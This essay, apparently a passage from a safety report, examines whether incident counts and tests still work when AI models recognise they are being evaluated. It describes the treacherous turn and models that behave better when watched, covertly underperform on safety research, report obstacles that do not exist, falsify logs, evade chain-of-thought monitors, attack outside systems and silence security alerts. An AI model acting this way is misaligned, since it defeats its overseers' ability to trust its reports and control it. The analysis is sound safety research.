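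Using an indicator to choose between models also makes it less reliable for judging the model chosen. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model that are equally likely to cheat, each averaging 25 recorded events, and releases the one with the lowest count. By chance alone, that version would have a count of about 17 or 18, so it would look roughly 30 per cent safer than it is. If the versions differ in how well they conceal cheating, the developer will also tend to pick one that conceals it well. The developer would need an indicator that played no part in the choice to judge the released version.

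OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. If a poor result leads the company to stop a training run or return to an earlier version, the measurement influences which models are kept. This pressure is much weaker than that from scoring every run, and measuring a problem without acting on it would make little sense.

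The same difficulty arises with people. At Texas City, BP tracked the rise in accidental releases but did not use it to manage the site. Keeping an indicator out of the bonus formula protects it from manipulation, but may leave nobody with a strong reason to act on it. If a high number triggers a shutdown, managers have a reason to keep it low, even if their bonuses don't depend on it.

No arrangement removes this conflict completely, but it helps if the people who measure the indicator don't benefit from a low number. An outside evaluator could run secret tasks on a new model and tell the developer which kinds of fault it found without handing over the tasks. The developer would learn less than from the full transcripts and would take longer to fix the faults, but the evaluator could reuse the tasks on the next model, as long as it kept them out of the developer's training data.

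## Whether indicators work on a model that knows it is watched

An evaluator can keep its test tasks out of a developer's training data, but a model may still recognise them as tests and behave differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. It is the basis of an argument that near-miss counts and leading indicators will fail for the most capable AI systems, even if every company reports honestly. The argument has three premises:

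1. An indicator is useful only if its relation to accidents holds in future.
2. Engineers learned these relations from systems that do not respond to observation. A corroded valve sticks whether or not an inspector is standing next to it.
3. A capable model may recognise that people are observing it and behave better while they are.

If all three are true, a quiet record may show only that the model recognised when people were looking.

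### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, contains the most extreme version of the argument. Bostrom imagines a period in which AI drives trucks and controls military drones. At first there are terrible accidents, but they become rarer as the systems get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then develop a much more general AI in a sandbox. Its behaviour there also improves as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals without warning once it is strong enough.

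If a dangerous AI and a safe one would both behave well while weak, observing good behaviour at that stage cannot help anyone tell which one they have. Accident counts, near misses and test results would all improve right up to the disaster. Extrapolating from lesser events would also fail, because there would be none.

Bostrom adds that an AI might malfunction on purpose, so that the engineers who investigate learn a false lesson and trust its successor more. He also describes a case in which the AI doesn't need to deceive anyone at first. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, the best way to do this is to be helpful and earn money. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing in the early years, because the AI had nothing to hide.

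This argument shows that disaster can follow a spotless record, but not how likely that is. The deceptive version requires an AI to have goals its operators would reject, realise early on that it should wait, and almost never slip up.

### Valves and pilots

An indicator can still be useful if its relation to accidents weakens somewhat. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that the company's models behaved differently in a safety test than in real use, but that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Such a test can help a developer choose the safer of two models even if it can't predict how many incidents either will cause. OpenAI also built tests from the failures of a paused model and found that improving scores on them led to safer behaviour in real use. These are the company's own findings, but they suggest that test results are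 still somewhat related to real behaviour.

The premise that a system does not respond to observation holds for valves but not for aviation. Pilots know that recorders are running, and airlines still learn a lot from the recordings. One reason is that the recorders run on every flight, so there are no unrecorded flights that might differ from the recorded ones. Another is that pilots are on board and want to land safely whether or not anyone is recording.

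AI developers can record what their models do, much as flight recorders record what pilots do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. But developers can't count on a model having anything like a pilot's own interest in landing safely. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI points out that a model that behaves well only because it expects monitoring may misbehave wherever it wrongly believes there is none. Bostrom's AI also becomes so powerful that the recordings stop mattering, which never happens with a pilot.

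### How often models recognise tests

In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI examined evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3 model by giving successive versions of it tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Over one stretch of training, the share of responses in which o3 reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. According to OpenAI, this training aimed only to make o3 more capable and included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, so o3 was not calling every test an alignment test.

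Later models show more awareness, although the figures come from different tests and do not form a single trend. Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's responses at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI saw more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the American level within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

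Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it found internal signs that this awareness had shaped a particular choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32, 35 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But the blogger cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

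*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

Counting mentions of tests in the chain of thought misses any recognition that a model doesn't write down. AISI therefore uses two measures, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It counts how often models bring up testing unprompted, and separately asks them to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The second measure shows what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices during a task. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

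### What recognition does to behaviour

Models that recognise a test don't always behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and, wrongly, in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

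The gap seems to depend on what a model thinks the test is for. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this experimentally, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered its score. They caution that the test and real cases match only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

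Other experiments suggest that the perceived purpose matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly flawed tasks. This version refused dangerous requests about as reliably as the ordinary one unless it had been told that it would be graded and could see the grader.

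There is also evidence of models behaving better under observation, as the argument predicts:

- Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one tempting task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told it that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The blogger calls the findings very tentative.
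- Anthropic suppressed one internal sign of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to the company's report as quoted by Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase.
- Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten mostly older models a rule to follow in everyday dilemmas. The models' compliance differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether they were told that someone might be monitoring them, as Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*.

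So whether models behave better when they recognise that they are being watched depends on the model and the test. Taken at face value, the score in Hsu and Arnesen's test would have made the models look more dangerous than they were in use, but that error is at least on the cautious side. Fable 5.2 is more worrying because a developer could mistake its 7 per cent for its usual rate.

A model that mistakes reality for a test is also dangerous. One Claude model stopped an attack when it realised the target was real, but a model that thinks it is being tested doesn't have that reason to stop.

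Two tests of o3 show how hard it can be to interpret a change in awareness. OpenAI ran both on a version from late in capability training and on the released model. In the first test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, misaligned behaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of responses, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. In the second, the model learns that a high score would stop its release. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent, and reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the improvement in the first test came from better motives or the model still reasons about oversight but no longer writes it down.

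### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

That ambiguity matters more if chains of thought are becoming less informative in general. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI defines monitorability as how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information when a model misbehaves, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. It found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include such information and had more control over its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI called the decrease "substantial".

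The adversarial tests show that GPT-6.2 Astra can evade monitors, but not that it habitually does. However, monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and in some tests Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring, according to thezvi.

OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but the monitor would also have raised fewer flags if it had missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

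Forkast reports that monitors that saw only the models' actions, and not their reasoning, did better on Astra than on Sol, which makes a real improvement more plausible. Such monitors still have to recognise harmful actions, and an attack on a server is easier to recognise than a subtly weakened piece of research.

### Detectable misbehaviour

One reply to this argument is that the models of 2026 misbehave in ways people detect. OpenAI's agents left extensive records of their attack on Hugging Face. Their chains of thought were among the few ways to reconstruct the attack, as a critic of Astra's design told Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). The agents filled a message board with their plans, which is good evidence that they were not following Bostrom's deceptive strategy of waiting until nobody could stop them.

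The reply is weaker evidence about later models, and the known cases are only those that somebody detected. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases, according to The Decoder. Asking the models did not solve this, because they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

OpenAI later found a case that its monitors had mostly missed. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the company's account. Researchers noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety research tasks, or reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought showed no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag misalignment. OpenAI then gave Astra matched programming tasks, some presented as safety research and others as AI capabilities research. Astra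 met about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring criteria on the safety tasks and about 16 per cent on the capabilities tasks.

There is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. An OpenAI researcher suggested that Astra may have found the tasks questionable but been reluctant to refuse openly. The problem was still detectable, but people had to notice the poor work and then compare results on matched tasks. That comparison did not rely on Astra's reasoning, though it could have failed if Astra had recognised the tasks as a test.

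### Outside records

Records kept by other organisations don't depend on what the model discloses, so a model can't keep an event out of them by omitting it from its chain of thought. Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own systems, and AISI's security team noticed data leaving its network.

However, the agent must not be able to interfere with the records. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent apparently thought this included monitoring notifications, so it silenced the alerts without trying to deceive anyone.

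Outside records also mostly cover things that have already gone wrong. They are good at revealing that a model attacked a company last week, but they can't show that a model with no history of attacks would attack if it had the chance. In a treacherous turn, neither the outside records nor the developer's own would show a problem until it was too late.

### Measuring awareness inside the model

If researchers could detect in a model's internal activity that it is aware of being tested, they could discount the tests in which this awareness appears. They could also suppress the awareness and see whether the model behaves worse, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Detecting it this way would be especially useful when the chain of thought shows no sign of it.

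The available methods are still unreliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a known marker when it treats a situation as a test, so the researchers could check their methods against the marker. Changing the model's instructions had a large effect on how often the marker appeared, while changing its internal activity had less effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* adds that internal detectors can respond to the format of a test instead of the model's recognition that it is being tested.

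Even an accurate reading wouldn't explain why a model is aware that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that strengthening internal features associated with sycophancy in the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b increased awareness about as much as strengthening features associated with scheming. Sycophancy may therefore lead a model to look for signs of a test. In Bostrom's example of the sponsor, the AI has nothing to conceal until it discovers the electrodes, so internal measurements would find no concealment before then. Training a model to produce good readings could also make them less informative, as with chains of thought.

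Outside assessors will examine some of these questions at OpenAI. According to thezvi, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months there, partly to judge whether the company could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. Another organisation, Goodfire, will study the models' internal activity.

### What silence is worth

Awareness affects alarms and silence very differently. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that an indicator raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe models. It catches 80 per cent of dangerous models if they don't recognise the test, but only 20 per cent if many of them do and behave well. In the first case, the probability that a model is dangerous after the indicator stays silent is

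(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.023.

The table gives the other results, along with two more extreme cases.

| Dangerous models the indicator catches | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 2% |
| 20% | 31% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| None | 0% | 10.5% |

At a catch rate of 20 per cent, an alarm still raises the probability of danger from 10 to about 30 per cent, which is ample reason to pause and investigate. The absence of an alarm lowers it only to 9 per cent. A developer can therefore act on an alarm without knowing exactly how aware its model is of being watched, but the absence of one offers little reassurance without good evidence that the indicator would have caught a dangerous model.

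The bottom row is the treacherous turn. Silence makes danger slightly more likely, because only safe models ever set off the alarm.

More tests help if they miss dangerous models independently of one another. If nine such tests each catch 20 per cent of dangerous models and none flags a particular model, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent, the same as after passing one test that catches 80 per cent. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. If every model gets the same result on all nine tests, the last eight add no information, and the probability stays at the 9 per cent reached after the first.

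Running a test more times can compensate for partial awareness. If a model cheats in 34 per cent of runs, as Fable 5.2 did, ten independent runs have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one case of cheating. At a rate of 7 per cent the chance falls to about 52 per cent, but 50 runs raise it to 97 per cent. More runs do not help if the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test.

GPT-6 Astra is a real case of silence, with a perfect score on OpenAI's scope test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the score as a sign of better alignment. That may be right, but OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face incident, Astra often recognises tests, and it carried out attacks in AISI's simulation. The score would be more reassuring if Astra also stayed within its limits in comparable real work. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use.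 This will work best for common events such as ignored warnings, because real attacks on outsiders should be too rare to compare.
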